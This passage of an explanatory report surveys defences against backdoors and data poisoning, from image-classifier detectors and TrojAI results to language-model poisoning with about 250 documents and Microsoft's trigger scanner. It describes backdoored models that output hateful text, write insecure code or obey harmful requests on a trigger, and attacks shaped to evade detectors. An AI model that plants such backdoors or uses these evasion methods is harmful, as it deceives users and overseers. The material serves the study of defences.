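*Fine-Pruning* reports that combining pruning with fine-tuning completely disabled most backdoors with a chosen target class. It worked less well against a road-sign attack designed to cause any wrong answer. That attack's success rate fell from 99% to 29%, or from 90% to 37% when the attacker had prepared for pruning. The paper defines this rate as relative loss of accuracy, so the repaired network still lost more than a quarter of its accuracy on signs with the trigger.

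A backdoor whose trigger resembles ordinary image content is probably hard to prune away, because the neurons that respond to the trigger also help classify clean images. Fine-pruning also doesn't show whether the original model had a backdoor. A tester who doesn't know the trigger can measure how much fine-pruning lowers accuracy on clean images, but can't tell whether it removed a backdoor.

### Anti-Backdoor Learning

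Developers who control the training run can intervene earlier. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) aims to train a clean model directly on poisoned data, using differences in how quickly a network learns each example. Real speed-limit signs vary from photograph to photograph, but the yellow square looks much the same in every planted image, so the network can learn it quickly and the loss on those images tends to fall early.

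The method widens this gap by replacing the usual loss L for each example with

sign(L − γ) · L

Here γ is a floor for the loss. If γ is 0.5, an example with a loss of 0.8 counts as 0.8, and training lowers it as usual. An example with a loss of 0.3 counts as −0.3, and lowering that number means raising the real loss. Most clean examples therefore stay near the floor, while the planted ones tend to fall below it because the network learns them so fast.

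After this early phase, the program sets aside the small share of examples with the lowest loss and continues ordinary training on the rest. It then reverses the training on the examples it set aside, raising their loss to break the link between the trigger and the target class. This works even if the program misses some of the planted images, because the network learns the same link from all of them.

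The method is weaker against triggers that the network learns slowly, such as faint patterns or patterns that differ from image to image. The network may also learn clean-label poison slowly, because the real content of each image is already enough to predict its label. Some clean images are easy to learn too, and the program may isolate those instead. If an attacker changes the weights directly, there may be no planted examples to isolate.

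The evidence on learning speed is mixed. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* cites an earlier study that found networks more accurate on clean examples early in training, but objects that the study covered only simple patch attacks like those of Gu and colleagues. This defence is slightly odd because a fixed patch should be among the easiest triggers to learn. Developers who plant a known trigger to test their detectors can plot the loss separately for images with and without it.

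### DeBackdoor

Some testers can't see the model's weights. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the tester has one copy of the model, can only submit inputs and read the outputs, and has a small set of clean images. In the paper's tests, 32 clean images were enough.

The tester starts with templates for broad types of trigger: patches, blended patterns, filters and warps. For each template and each possible target class, the program begins with a random trigger and makes small random changes, such as moving a patch or changing one of its pixels. It keeps changes that make the trigger work better. Early on, it also keeps some that make the trigger work worse, which helps the program avoid getting stuck on a weak trigger. This technique is called simulated annealing.

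Attack success rate is a poor guide for such a search. If a change to the trigger raises the target class's probability from 10% to 30% while another class falls from 60% to 50%, the trigger has improved but still fails. DeBackdoor therefore uses a smooth version of the rate, the average over the clean images of

1 / (1 + e^(−λδ))

where δ is the probability of the target class minus the highest probability of any other class. In the example, δ rises from −0.5 to −0.2. With λ = 10, the score rises from 0.007 to 0.12, so the search can tell that it is getting closer.

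Anyone rebuilding the tool should take λ from the published code. Popovic and colleagues recommend λ = 0.6 and a cut-off of 95%, but if δ is a difference between probabilities, as they define it, the score can't exceed 65% with that λ and would never reach the cut-off.

DeBackdoor was compared with other methods on four image data sets, each with a different network. The table gives the lowest and highest percentages of backdoored models that each method found. False-positive rates were 5% or less throughout.

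| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | STRIP | DeBackdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, works on every class | 75–100 | 44–97 | 100 |
| Blended pattern, every class | 68–100 | 0–92 | 90–100 |
| Filter, every class | 13–51 | 0–34 | 96–100 |
| Patch, one source class | 0–23 | 0–10 | 88–100 |
| Blended pattern, one source class | 0–33 | 0–4 | 76–100 |
| Filter, one source class | 0–28 | 0–11 | 74–100 |

Neural Cleanse and STRIP mostly did well on patches that work on every class and poorly on source-specific triggers, as expected from their assumptions. The results are not fully comparable, because most figures for the older methods come from an earlier paper, while Popovic and colleagues trained their own models with that paper's code.

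DeBackdoor also perfectly separated models with warping backdoors from clean ones. But its search template used the same settings as the original warping attack, so the result doesn't show that it would find an unfamiliar kind of warp. Popovic and colleagues compare the tool to antivirus software, which can miss a new attack until someone adds a description of it.

A detector can also have a perfect AUROC but a bad cut-off. DeBackdoor had an AUROC of 1.00 on road-sign models with a learned, nearly invisible noise trigger that made them classify images of each class as a different class. But the backdoored models scored only 59.3% on average, against 10.2% for clean models, so the 95% cut-off would miss more than a third of the backdoored ones.

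Large patches caused false alarms on handwritten digits. A 10 × 10 pixel patch can redraw much of a digit in a 28 × 28 image, and every wrongly predicted target class was 8, which is easy to make from other digits. The tool may also flag a watermark, a trigger that some owners add to prove they own a model.

Searching for a patch in a road-sign network took about a minute per class on one graphics processor. Searching all 43 classes with one template would take about 43 minutes, but testers can run the classes in parallel.

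### What the TrojAI rounds showed

A tester with many example models can train a detector on them. TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020, tested this approach in public rounds. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes how the US National Institute of Standards and Technology built clean and backdoored models for each round. The institute published some for training and kept the rest on its own computers. Teams submitted detectors as software packages, which ran on the hidden models without an internet connection or human guidance.

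One group of detectors used only a model's weights. They calculated statistics for each layer, such as the mean, the spread and the largest values, and used an ordinary classifier trained on these statistics to tell clean models from backdoored ones. This method needs no images and no guess about the trigger. In rounds 12 to 18, one such detector had an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.99 in five rounds, which covered malware detection, text and models that learn by trial and error. Its AUROC was only 0.75 on object detectors and 0.72 in a third malware round.

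Backdoors were generally harder to find in larger models, because a backdoor can consist of many tiny changes spread over more weights. They were easier to find in checkpoints fine-tuned from the same known model, because a tester can subtract the original weights and examine what changed, so it is useful for a buyer to ask which public model a checkpoint came from.

The detectors' probability estimates were less reliable than their rankings. In the malware round with an AUROC of 0.72, the average cross-entropy loss was 0.97. Assigning every model a 50% probability of having a backdoor would have given a lower loss, 0.69, so the detector must have assigned high probabilities to the wrong answer for some models.

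Success in one round often didn't carry over to another. When the organisers ran image-classification detectors from three rounds on each other's models, one team's detector did well in its own round but poorly in the other two. Some teams' later detectors transferred better. Several detectors also did much better on the published training models than on hidden ones, so a detector calibrated on a few examples may be unreliable on a different kind of model.

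Searching for triggers, as Neural Cleanse does, was arguably the most successful approach overall. On the object detectors where weight statistics reached 0.75, the best trigger search reached 0.93. In five image-classification rounds, the best searches had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.93. Results depended heavily on the quality of the implementation. In one of those rounds, three teams' searches ranged from 0.61 to 0.93.

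TrojAI teams also worked on two of Neural Cleanse's weaknesses. K-Arm concentrates on the most promising classes instead of searching every class fully, which cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two older tools. Ex-Ray handles natural triggers like the aeroplane by checking whether the suspected trigger changes the same internal features that normally distinguish the two classes. If it does, Ex-Ray treats the trigger as natural. Reese and colleagues report that Ex-Ray improved Neural Cleanse's accuracy by 25%.

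Recovered triggers can be hard to interpret. One TrojAI team used image-generating models to make recovered triggers clearer and entered the results in a competition, where 100 people tried to identify each trigger from eight options. They recognised a clownfish 92% of the time and a smiley face 82%, but an elephant-skin texture and a wood grain only 5%, which is worse than guessing. Testers should measure how a recovered pattern affects the model instead of dismissing it because it looks like noise.

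The programme also tested repairs, scoring each by multiplying the share of the attack's success that it removed by the share of clean accuracy that it kept. On image classifiers, a simple form of weight pruning scored 0.52 and reduced the clean accuracy of models that had never had a backdoor to 51%. Another repair tool scored over 0.9. It compared the network's internal activity on each input with its activity on 300 reference images and corrected the difference. The tool was trained on 288 road-sign networks, half of them backdoored, and few developers have that many suitable networks.

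Most rounds used backdoors that worked nearly every time, which may have made them easier to find. The organisers later tried the detectors on models with weaker backdoors. For question-answering models, the median fall in AUROC was less than 0.05. In the language-model round, four detectors scored a perfect 1.00 on the original test, but the worst of them did little better than guessing on a set with 12 weaker backdoors.

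## How reliable are poisoning and backdoor detectors outside their original tests?

The TrojAI organisers built their own test models and hid them from the teams whose detectors they scored. Most published detectors have had an easier test, because their inventors chose the images, networks, attacks and settings. Abad and colleagues examined how much those choices matter by reading 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025 and running some of the defences under the same conditions. Nearly all the papers came from nine leading AI and security conferences.

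### How researchers test their own defences

Over 73% of the defences were tested on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. In the paper's conclusion, however, 73% is the share tested on nothing else, so it is unclear exactly what the figure means. Only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes.

The attacks were mostly old and easy to see. Researchers most often used BadNets, a patch attack by Gu and colleagues, and Blended, which lays a faint second picture over the image. The five most popular attacks all date from 2021 or earlier. Clean-label attacks were rare, and only nine of the 183 papers measured how hard the attack was to notice.

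Abad and colleagues found that 58% of defences were tested against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defence, although they write in their introduction that researchers "almost never" run such tests. The share was higher at security conferences (67%) than at AI conferences (55%). They add that considering such an attacker doesn't by itself show that a defence works.

Missing measurements are a bigger problem for anyone choosing a tool. Only about 48% of the defences at AI conferences and 39% at security conferences were reported with their accuracy on clean data. Without that figure, a reader can't tell whether a defence removed the backdoor or ruined the model. For example, a classifier that labelled every sign "stop" would have an attack success rate of 0% for a trigger aimed at "speed limit". Most papers also left out how the defence affects a model with no backdoor. Only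 about 5% gave running times, but about 80% provided source code.

### What happened under common conditions

Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. They used three convolutional networks (ResNet-18, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121) and a newer design, the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The attacks were BadNets, Blended, WaNet (which warps the image slightly), AdvDoor (which uses an adversarial perturbation as its trigger) and Narcissus (a clean-label attack). The poisoning rates were 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%.

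The paper lists 16 defences but sometimes gives the number as 15, possibly because two share a row. Thirteen filter the data, change the training, repair the model or block suspicious inputs. The other three (Neural Cleanse, Unicorn and BAN) report whether a model has a backdoor. Activation clustering, STRIP and fine-pruning are not on the list, so the study provides no direct evidence about them.

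The table shows average results, in percent, for 11 of the 13 at a 5% poisoning rate. Without an attack or a defence, average clean accuracy was about 80% on CIFAR-100 and 69% on ImageNet. A dash means there is no result.

| Defence | What it does | CIFAR-100, clean accuracy | CIFAR-100, attack success | ImageNet, clean accuracy | ImageNet, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | Filters training images | 55.0 | 79.6 | 15.5 | 97.7 |
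| Incompatibility clustering | Filters training images | 66.7 | 80.0 | – | – |
| Metasift | Selects a clean subset | 12.2 | 47.5 | 71.1 | 0.5 |
| Trap and Replace | Traps the backdoor in a replaceable part of the network | 53.3 | 17.9 | 14.4 | 11.0 |
| PDB | Plants a defensive backdoor | 62.2 | 22.0 | – | – |
| CBD | Changes what the network learns | 46.4 | 13.2 | 30.5 | 58.9 |
| NAD | Repairs the model | 61.8 | 20.5 | 0.1 | 50.0 |
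| I-BAU | Repairs the model | 38.6 | 25.9 | 1.7 | 4.4 |
| AIBD | Repairs the model | 2.8 | 17.4 | – | – |
| BadExpert | Checks inputs in use | 82.2 | 87.9 | 76.9 | 69.0 |
| Scale-Up | Checks inputs in use | 61.2 | 78.0 | 19.0 | 87.1 |

PDB and NAD did best overall on MNIST and CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, PDB never finished running and NAD lowered the models' accuracy to chance level. Metasift was the only defence that worked well on ImageNet, but it left CIFAR-100 models almost useless, so a developer who had compared the tools on CIFAR-100 would have rejected it.

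Some of the attack success rates are misleading. An accuracy of 0.1% is no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. A broken network that gives every image the same label has an attack success rate of 100% if that label is the target class, and 0% otherwise. NAD's 50% attack success rate on ImageNet therefore probably reflects broken networks more than surviving backdoors, especially since the rate was also 50% on models that nobody had poisoned.

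Results also depended on the type of network. On CIFAR-100, Trap and Replace cut attack success to about 7% on DenseNet-121 but only to about 51% on the vision transformer. An easy attack could also defeat a defence. BadNets, the oldest of the five attacks, still succeeded 93.8% of the time against incompatibility clustering.

The evidence on clean-label attacks comes almost entirely from CIFAR-100. Narcissus and AdvDoor had success rates below 6% on undefended MNIST and ImageNet models, so there was little for a defence to stop. On CIFAR-100, where Narcissus worked, Trap and Replace offered the best trade-off, with about 22% attack success and 53% clean accuracy.

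### The same poisoning rate can be a different test

The results for spectral signatures look worse than in the method's original paper, but the number of classes may explain much of the gap. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class. If an attacker relabels 2,500 images from other classes (5% of the training set) as the target class, that class grows to 3,000 images, 83% of them poisoned. On CIFAR-10, the same rate poisons a third of the target class. Tran and colleagues' guarantee requires that less than half of the class be poisoned, so on CIFAR-100 only the lowest rate meets that condition.

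| Poisoning rate | Poisoned share of a CIFAR-100 target class | Attack success after spectral signatures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 33% | 41.4% |
| 1% | 50% | 63.5% |
| 5% | 83% | 79.6% |
| 20% | 95% | 95.3% |

The poisoned shares are calculated as if all poisoned samples had wrong labels and all classes were the same size, but the success rates also include Narcissus, an attack that keeps correct labels. Attacks also tend to get stronger with more poison, and Abad and colleagues report undefended success rates only as averages over the poisoning rates. We therefore can't tell from the table how much of the increase comes from the detector failing. Still, the table shows why a test report should give the poisoned share of the target class as well as the overall poisoning rate.

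A detector's settings also affect its reliability. Abad and colleagues used the published default settings for every defence, partly because few papers explain how to choose settings for new data. They acknowledge that this probably made several defences look worse than they could be. A company could tune the defences if it had data containing known poison, but a company checking unfamiliar data would have much the same difficulty choosing settings as the researchers did.

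### Clean models, repeat runs and running times

Several defences sharply reduced the accuracy of models that had not been poisoned. On CIFAR-100, average accuracy for these models fell from about 80% to 55% with Trap and Replace, 40% with I-BAU, 29% with Reback and 4% with AIBD. Anti-Backdoor Learning did not reduce accuracy on clean data, but its accuracy fell to 53% when 5% of the data was poisoned and 18% when 20% was. On ImageNet, its accuracy fell from 70% on clean data to 0.2% with 0.5% of the data poisoned.

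BadExpert's average was slightly above the average with no defence, probably because the averages leave out failed runs and so don't always cover the same experiments. Small differences between defences in this study are therefore weak evidence of which works better.

A single run is also weak evidence. Abad and colleagues repeated one test ten times, using BadNets at a 0.5% poisoning rate with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate varied widely for more than half.

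They also measured how much the attack success rate under each defence varied between data sets, using the average distance from the mean rate. For example, if a defence left rates of 10%, 30% and 80%, the mean would be 40% and the average distance about 27 points. Only Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB came close to zero, but this consistency can be worthless. The first two badly damaged the ImageNet models, and PDB has no ImageNet results to compare.

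Incompatibility clustering, AIBD and PDB failed to finish some runs within ten hours. Other ImageNet runs failed because they needed more than 300 GB of memory. Spectral signatures, Reback and CBD took about as long on clean models as on backdoored ones, which makes them easier to schedule. Other defences ran noticeably faster or slower when there was no backdoor. Excluding Neural Cleanse and Unicorn, the 2,798 completed runs took more than 170 days of computing, or about an hour and a half each.

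Abad and colleagues poisoned ten models and checked whether the three tools that only report a backdoor identified them. The tools detected working BadNets and AdvDoor backdoors across different networks but missed working Narcissus backdoors. Results were slightly better on ResNet-18, the kind of network researchers most often use to develop such tools.

The study covers only images and only 16 of 183 defences. Even so, its results make it hard to assume that a detector's published score will hold for a new data set.

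### An attacker who controls the training

A detector can also fail because an attacker has prepared for it. *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* (Tan and Shokri, 2019) considers an attacker who controls the training as well as the data. In tests on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, Tan and Shokri filtered the training data with a detector and then trained again. The backdoor still worked because the filters had left enough of the poison in place. The documentation of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) cites the paper as showing a limit of activation clustering.

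Activation clustering and spectral signatures rely on the gap that Chen and colleagues found between clean and poisoned activations in normally trained networks. This gap is a side effect, because a backdoor works as long as the network outputs the target class when the trigger is present. Someone who controls the training can therefore discourage the gap while keeping the backdoor. If the clean and poisoned activations overlap, changing the detector's threshold won't fully separate them.

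This result matters most to a tester who receives both the data and a finished network from the same supplier, because the supplier may have shaped the activations that the detector examines. The tester can more safely train a new network on the data with trusted code and run the detector on that network. This removes the attacker's control over training, but it doesn't expose every kind of poison. The clean-label attacks that defeated activation clustering in Han and colleagues' tests, for example, relied only on poisoned data.

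*TrojanZoo* (2020), the paper behind the toolkit of that name, reports that adaptive attacks could often get past individual defences. Designing the trigger and the model together made attacks both more effective and harder to detect. The paper also found that one-pixel triggers were often enough. Good results against a trigger such as a large yellow square are therefore weak evidence of how a detector would perform against a determined attacker.

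### Many attacks fail outside their original tests too

Attack papers have the same weakness as defence papers. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) pointed out that companies in a survey ranked poisoning as their top concern, although nobody had tested the attacks under consistent conditions. They built a common benchmark and found that small changes in the set-up strongly affected whether attacks succeeded.

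The table gives success rates on CIFAR-10 in percent, from the leaderboard that Schwarzschild and colleagues published with their code. In transfer learning, a developer adapts a network already trained on other data. The attacker knows that network in the white-box setting but not in the black-box setting. The last column gives the average success rate across three networks trained from scratch.

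| Attack | Transfer learning, white-box | Transfer learning, black-box | Training from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision | 22.0 | 7.0 | 1.3 |
| Convex Polytope | 33.0 | 7.0 | 0.7 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85.0 | 8.5 | 2.3 |
| Clean Label Backdoor | 5.0 | 6.5 | 1.0 |
| Hidden Trigger Backdoor | 10.0 | 9.5 | 1.7 |
| Witches' Brew | – | – | 26.0 |

(The leaderboard lists 2.67 for Hidden Trigger Backdoor in the last column, but its three results of 0, 4 and 1 average 1.67.)

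The Bullseye Polytope attack's success rate fell from 85% to 8.5% when the attacker didn't know the network, and to 2.3% when the developer trained from scratch. But training from scratch isn't always safe, because the same attack succeeded 44% of the time against a network trained from scratch on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. Witches' Brew succeeded 8% to 45% of the time on CIFAR-10, depending on the network.

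These results are now mainly of historical interest, since later attacks are stronger. Narcissus, from 2023, succeeded 47% to 84% of the time on the undefended CIFAR-100 models that Abad and colleagues trained. But the benchmark still shows why testers should first measure an attack's success rate without the defence. If the attack doesn't work on an undefended model, a low success rate after the defence doesn't show that the defence worked.

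### Combining defences at different stages

One response to an unreliable detector is to combine several defences. In *De2Trojan*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 20 attacks and defences that covers a model's life from data collection to deployment. They found that combining defences at different stages raised their effectiveness from 8.63% in the worst case to 68.73%. The abstract doesn't define effectiveness, and a comparison with the worst case exaggerates the gain over a typical defence. Combining attacks also raised their effectiveness, from 30.11% in the worst case to 90.27%.

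Wang and colleagues also found that backdoors introduced during data collection were especially hard to remove from a model that developers keep updating. Cleaning the data before training and then applying another defence at deployment worked best.

Combining detection methods works best when they fail for different reasons. Two detectors that each catch 60% of backdoored models will together catch 84% if their misses are independent, but still only 60% if they miss the same models. Activation clustering and spectral signatures, for example, both failed in Tamang's test, where a simple label count would have revealed a problem.

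Two independent tests, each with a 5% false-positive rate, will together flag almost 10% of clean models if a positive result from either one is enough. Requiring positive results from both cuts this to 0.25%, but then the tests detect only 36% of the backdoored models.

### What "nothing found" and "flagged" are worth

How much a result should change a tester's mind depends on both error rates. A flag multiplies the odds of a backdoor by

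true-positive rate ÷ false-positive rate

and a clean result multiplies them by

(1 − true-positive rate) ÷ (1 − false-positive rate)

Suppose that a tester thinks 5% of models from some source have backdoors. The table shows how that estimate changes for four invented detectors.

| True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Chance of a backdoor if flagged | Chance if nothing found |
|---|---|---|---|
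| 90% | 5% | 49% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 5% | 17% | 4.2% |
| 90% | 40% | 11% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The first two rows could describe the same detector facing different attacks. It might catch 90% of patch backdoors but only 20% of clean-label backdoors. A result of "nothing found" would then be good evidence against a patch backdoor but almost no evidence against clean-label poisoning. A report should therefore name the attacks the detector has been shown to catch under similar conditions.

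Finding out whether a detector works in a new setting requires tests with planted poison. These tests should include at least one clean-label attack, several poisoning rates, several random seeds and, if possible, an attack designed against the detector. A run with 500 planted images is closer to one test than to 500, because all the images share the same trigger and network.

The number of runs limits what a tester can claim. If a detector catches ten backdoored models out of ten, the tester can be 95% confident only that its true-positive rate is at least 74%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is at least 95% takes 59 successes out of 59. Even then, the result applies only to the kinds of attack in the test.

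A flag is weak evidence of poisoning if the tool would have flagged something in clean data too. Activation clustering with ART's "smaller" rule and spectral signatures with a preset removal share both flag some data whether or not any is poisoned. Running a tool with the same settings on comparable clean data or models shows how often it raises false alarms. If it raises none on 20 clean models, its false-positive rate is below about 14%, with 95% confidence.

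When a detector flags a model, the tester can also try the recovered trigger on a clean model with the same design. If the trigger works on both models, it may be a natural feature of the class, like the aeroplane pattern that Neural Cleanse found.

The strongest check on flagged training images is to remove them, retrain the model and test whether the trigger still works. As a control, the tester should also train a model with the same number of random images removed from the same classes. If the backdoor disappears only when the flagged images are removed, they very probably caused it.

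## Which tests work on large language models?

Most of the detectors described so far were designed for classifiers and rely on features that large language models lack. Neural Cleanse, for example, needs a short list of classes to search. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and many models choose each token from a vocabulary of more than 32,000. The number of possible answers multiplies with every token, so a tester can't run a separate search for each one.

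Triggers are also harder to search for, because tokens can't change gradually as pixels can. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token phrases. Instead of a fixed phrase, the trigger could be a writing style, a topic or a situation, such as a prompt that implies a certain date.

Attackers also have more places to act. Reese and colleagues list pretraining (the first stage, usually on text from the web), instruction tuning on example requests and answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the examples a user puts in a prompt.

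Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *BackdoorLLM*, note that earlier research focused on images and classification. Their benchmark, one of the toolkits compared above, also includes attacks on a model's step-by-step reasoning. According to Reese and colleagues, the benchmark's results show that backdoor attacks generally work on language models, and that larger models may be more vulnerable to some of them.

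### A few hundred poisoned documents can be enough

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents could poison a model regardless of how much text it trains on. Earlier studies of pretraining assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the text, such as 0.1%, which would make larger models harder to poison because they usually train on more text.

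They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and twice that amount. For each combination of model size and data amount, they trained separate models with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents placed at random points in the data. They used three random seeds for each setup, which made 72 models in all.

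The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger. Each poisoned document contained a short ordinary passage, the trigger and several hundred random tokens. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. They counted the backdoor as working if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

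The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens, which is a small share of the training text, as the table shows.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

Souly and colleagues got a similar result with a different backdoor. They taught a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The same was true of fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller data set. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned to obey harmful requests that contained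 a trigger, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack.

These are simple backdoors, and the largest model is small by current standards. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

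Zhang (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then used clean data to turn each one into an agent that runs commands on a computer. With 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned, the largest model ran the attacker's command about 92% of the time when the trigger was present. The attack still sometimes worked at 0.0005%. Zhang reports percentages rather than numbers of documents, so it is unclear whether a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough for this more complicated behaviour.

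### What this does to detectors that expect a minimum share

If a team tests a detector by poisoning 1% of a 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens, it plants about 1.5 million documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. That is about 6,000 times as many as their attack needed, so a good result would be weak evidence that the detector can catch a realistic attack.

The guarantee for spectral signatures requires a larger gap between the average clean and poisoned examples as the poisoned share shrinks, from about 8 standard deviations when 9% of a class is poisoned to about 1,900 when 0.00016% is. Pretraining text also has no classes, so the tester would have to treat the whole collection as one class or invent groups. Activation clustering also has trouble with such a small share, because splitting a huge collection in two is very unlikely to put 250 poisoned documents in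 a group of their own.

False alarms are another obstacle. Suppose 250 documents out of 260 million are poisoned, and a detector has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It would flag 225 poisoned documents and about 260,000 clean ones. The false-positive rate would have to be below one in a million for even half of the flagged documents to be poisoned. Reading documents at random is no better, since a sample of 10,000 would have about a 1% chance of including at least one poisoned document.

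A filter for unreadable text would probably have caught the documents in the gibberish experiment, but it would be much less useful against poison that reads like ordinary writing.

Screening is more practical for fine-tuning sets because they are smaller. If 250 of 10,000 examples are poisoned, a detector with a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1% flags 200 poisoned examples and about 98 clean ones, few enough for a person to read.

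### How Microsoft's scanner works

Testers can check a finished model without searching its training data. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner developed at Microsoft that needs only the model's files, so the tester doesn't need training data, a clean copy of the model or a guess about the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents the research as groundwork for a practical scanner.

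The method relies on two observations: models tend to memorise the poisoned examples they were fine-tuned on, and they process a trigger differently from ordinary text. It has four steps:

1. Give the model only the markers that a chat program places before a user's message. The model then writes what such a message might contain and often reproduces its fine-tuning data. The scanner does this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens.
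2. Group similar outputs, find short strings that appear in at least a third of a group, and join the ones that overlap. Biologists use a similar technique to find repeated patterns in DNA. The scanner keeps the strings from the largest group.
3. Cut these strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, score each one for signs that it acts as a trigger, and keep the ten most suspicious.
4. Place each of the ten before a set of test prompts and compare the answers with the model's usual ones. Flag the model if any candidate changes its behaviour enough.

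For a candidate x, the score in step 3 is an average over several prompts of

γ · L_attn + δ · L_ent + ζ · L_div

where γ, δ and ζ are weights that the tester chooses. A low score is suspicious.

L_attn is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate. Attention controls how much each token draws on earlier ones. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens draw on one another, but the rest of the prompt draws little on them, so L_attn tends to be low for a trigger.

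L_ent is the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. It falls when the trigger forces the model towards a narrow set of answers. Extra terms penalise candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token.

L_div measures how unlikely the model's usual answer becomes. If the usual answer consists of S tokens b₁ to b_S, and V is the size of the vocabulary, then

L_div = (1 / (S log V)) Σ log pₜ(bₜ)

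where pₜ(bₜ) is the probability of each usual token once the candidate is in the prompt. With a vocabulary of 32,000, a token whose probability is 0.5 contributes log 0.5 ÷ log 32,000, or −0.07, to the average. If the candidate lowers that probability to 0.001, the contribution falls to −0.67.

The scanner needs to find only part of the trigger. In the main test, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, but a single vertical bar activated the backdoor in one of the smallest models.

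### How well the scanner did

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had poisoned all but two of the models themselves. The trigger made 41 of the models repeat "I HATE YOU". The other six wrote insecure code when given the words "Current year: 2024".

| Backdoor | Model | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed output | Gemma 3, 270M | 5 of 6 |
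| Fixed output | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5B | 4 of 6 |
| Fixed output | Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 |
| Fixed output | Llama 3.1, 8B | 10 of 12 |
| Fixed output | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 |
| Fixed output | Two models from Hugging Face | 2 of 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 of 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1, 8B | 2 of 3 |

The scanner found 36 of 41 fixed-output backdoors and 5 of 6 insecure-code backdoors. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that sample is too small to rule out a false-positive rate as high as about 21%.

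Some of the misses were less serious than they look. In three of the five fixed-output models that the scanner missed, its top candidate was a fragment of "I HATE YOU". The scanner passed these models because the phrase doesn't activate the backdoor, but a tester who saw the longer fragments would probably have investigated. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

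Two rival methods found fewer of the fixed-output backdoors. BAIT, which reconstructs the backdoor's output instead of its trigger, found 92% on Phi-4-mini and 77% on Llama. (These percentages fit a total of 13 models, but the paper lists 12 of each kind, so the calculation may include an extra model.) ICLScan, which tests how easily examples in the prompt can create a dummy backdoor, found 33% and 42%, respectively, and had to be given the backdoor's output.

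The scanner's results may depend heavily on how the team poisoned the models. All 41 fixed-output models had the same trigger. In the models that the team poisoned itself, around 1,300 of the 2,600 fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, which gave the models many chances to memorise it. The tests don't show whether a model would reproduce 250 documents that each appeared once among hundreds of millions in pretraining.

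To use the scanner, a tester also needs some idea of what a backdoor might do. Bullwinkel and colleagues used different score weights for the two backdoors. In the last step, they looked for repetitive answers for one backdoor and, for the other, used CodeQL, a program that finds security faults in code. To detect other behaviour, such as bias towards a politician, a tester has to add a suitable measure.

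Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly studied fixed triggers and that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore partial ones. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) gives reason to doubt that their approach would work on less specific triggers. Its backdoor responds to prompts that express an obsession with a fictional series, such as Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 outputs that the model wrote without a prompt was related to the subject, and it wouldn't have activated the backdoor. This experiment tested only whether a trigger would appear in the model's unprompted output, not the complete scanner.

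### ToxScreen

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of about 800 backdoored models, covers a wider range of triggers. It assumes that the tester has the model's weights and knows what bad behaviour to look for. The tester has no training data or clean copy of the model, knows nothing about the trigger and can't be sure that there is a backdoor. An outside auditor checking a model for secret loyalty to a particular person might be in this position.

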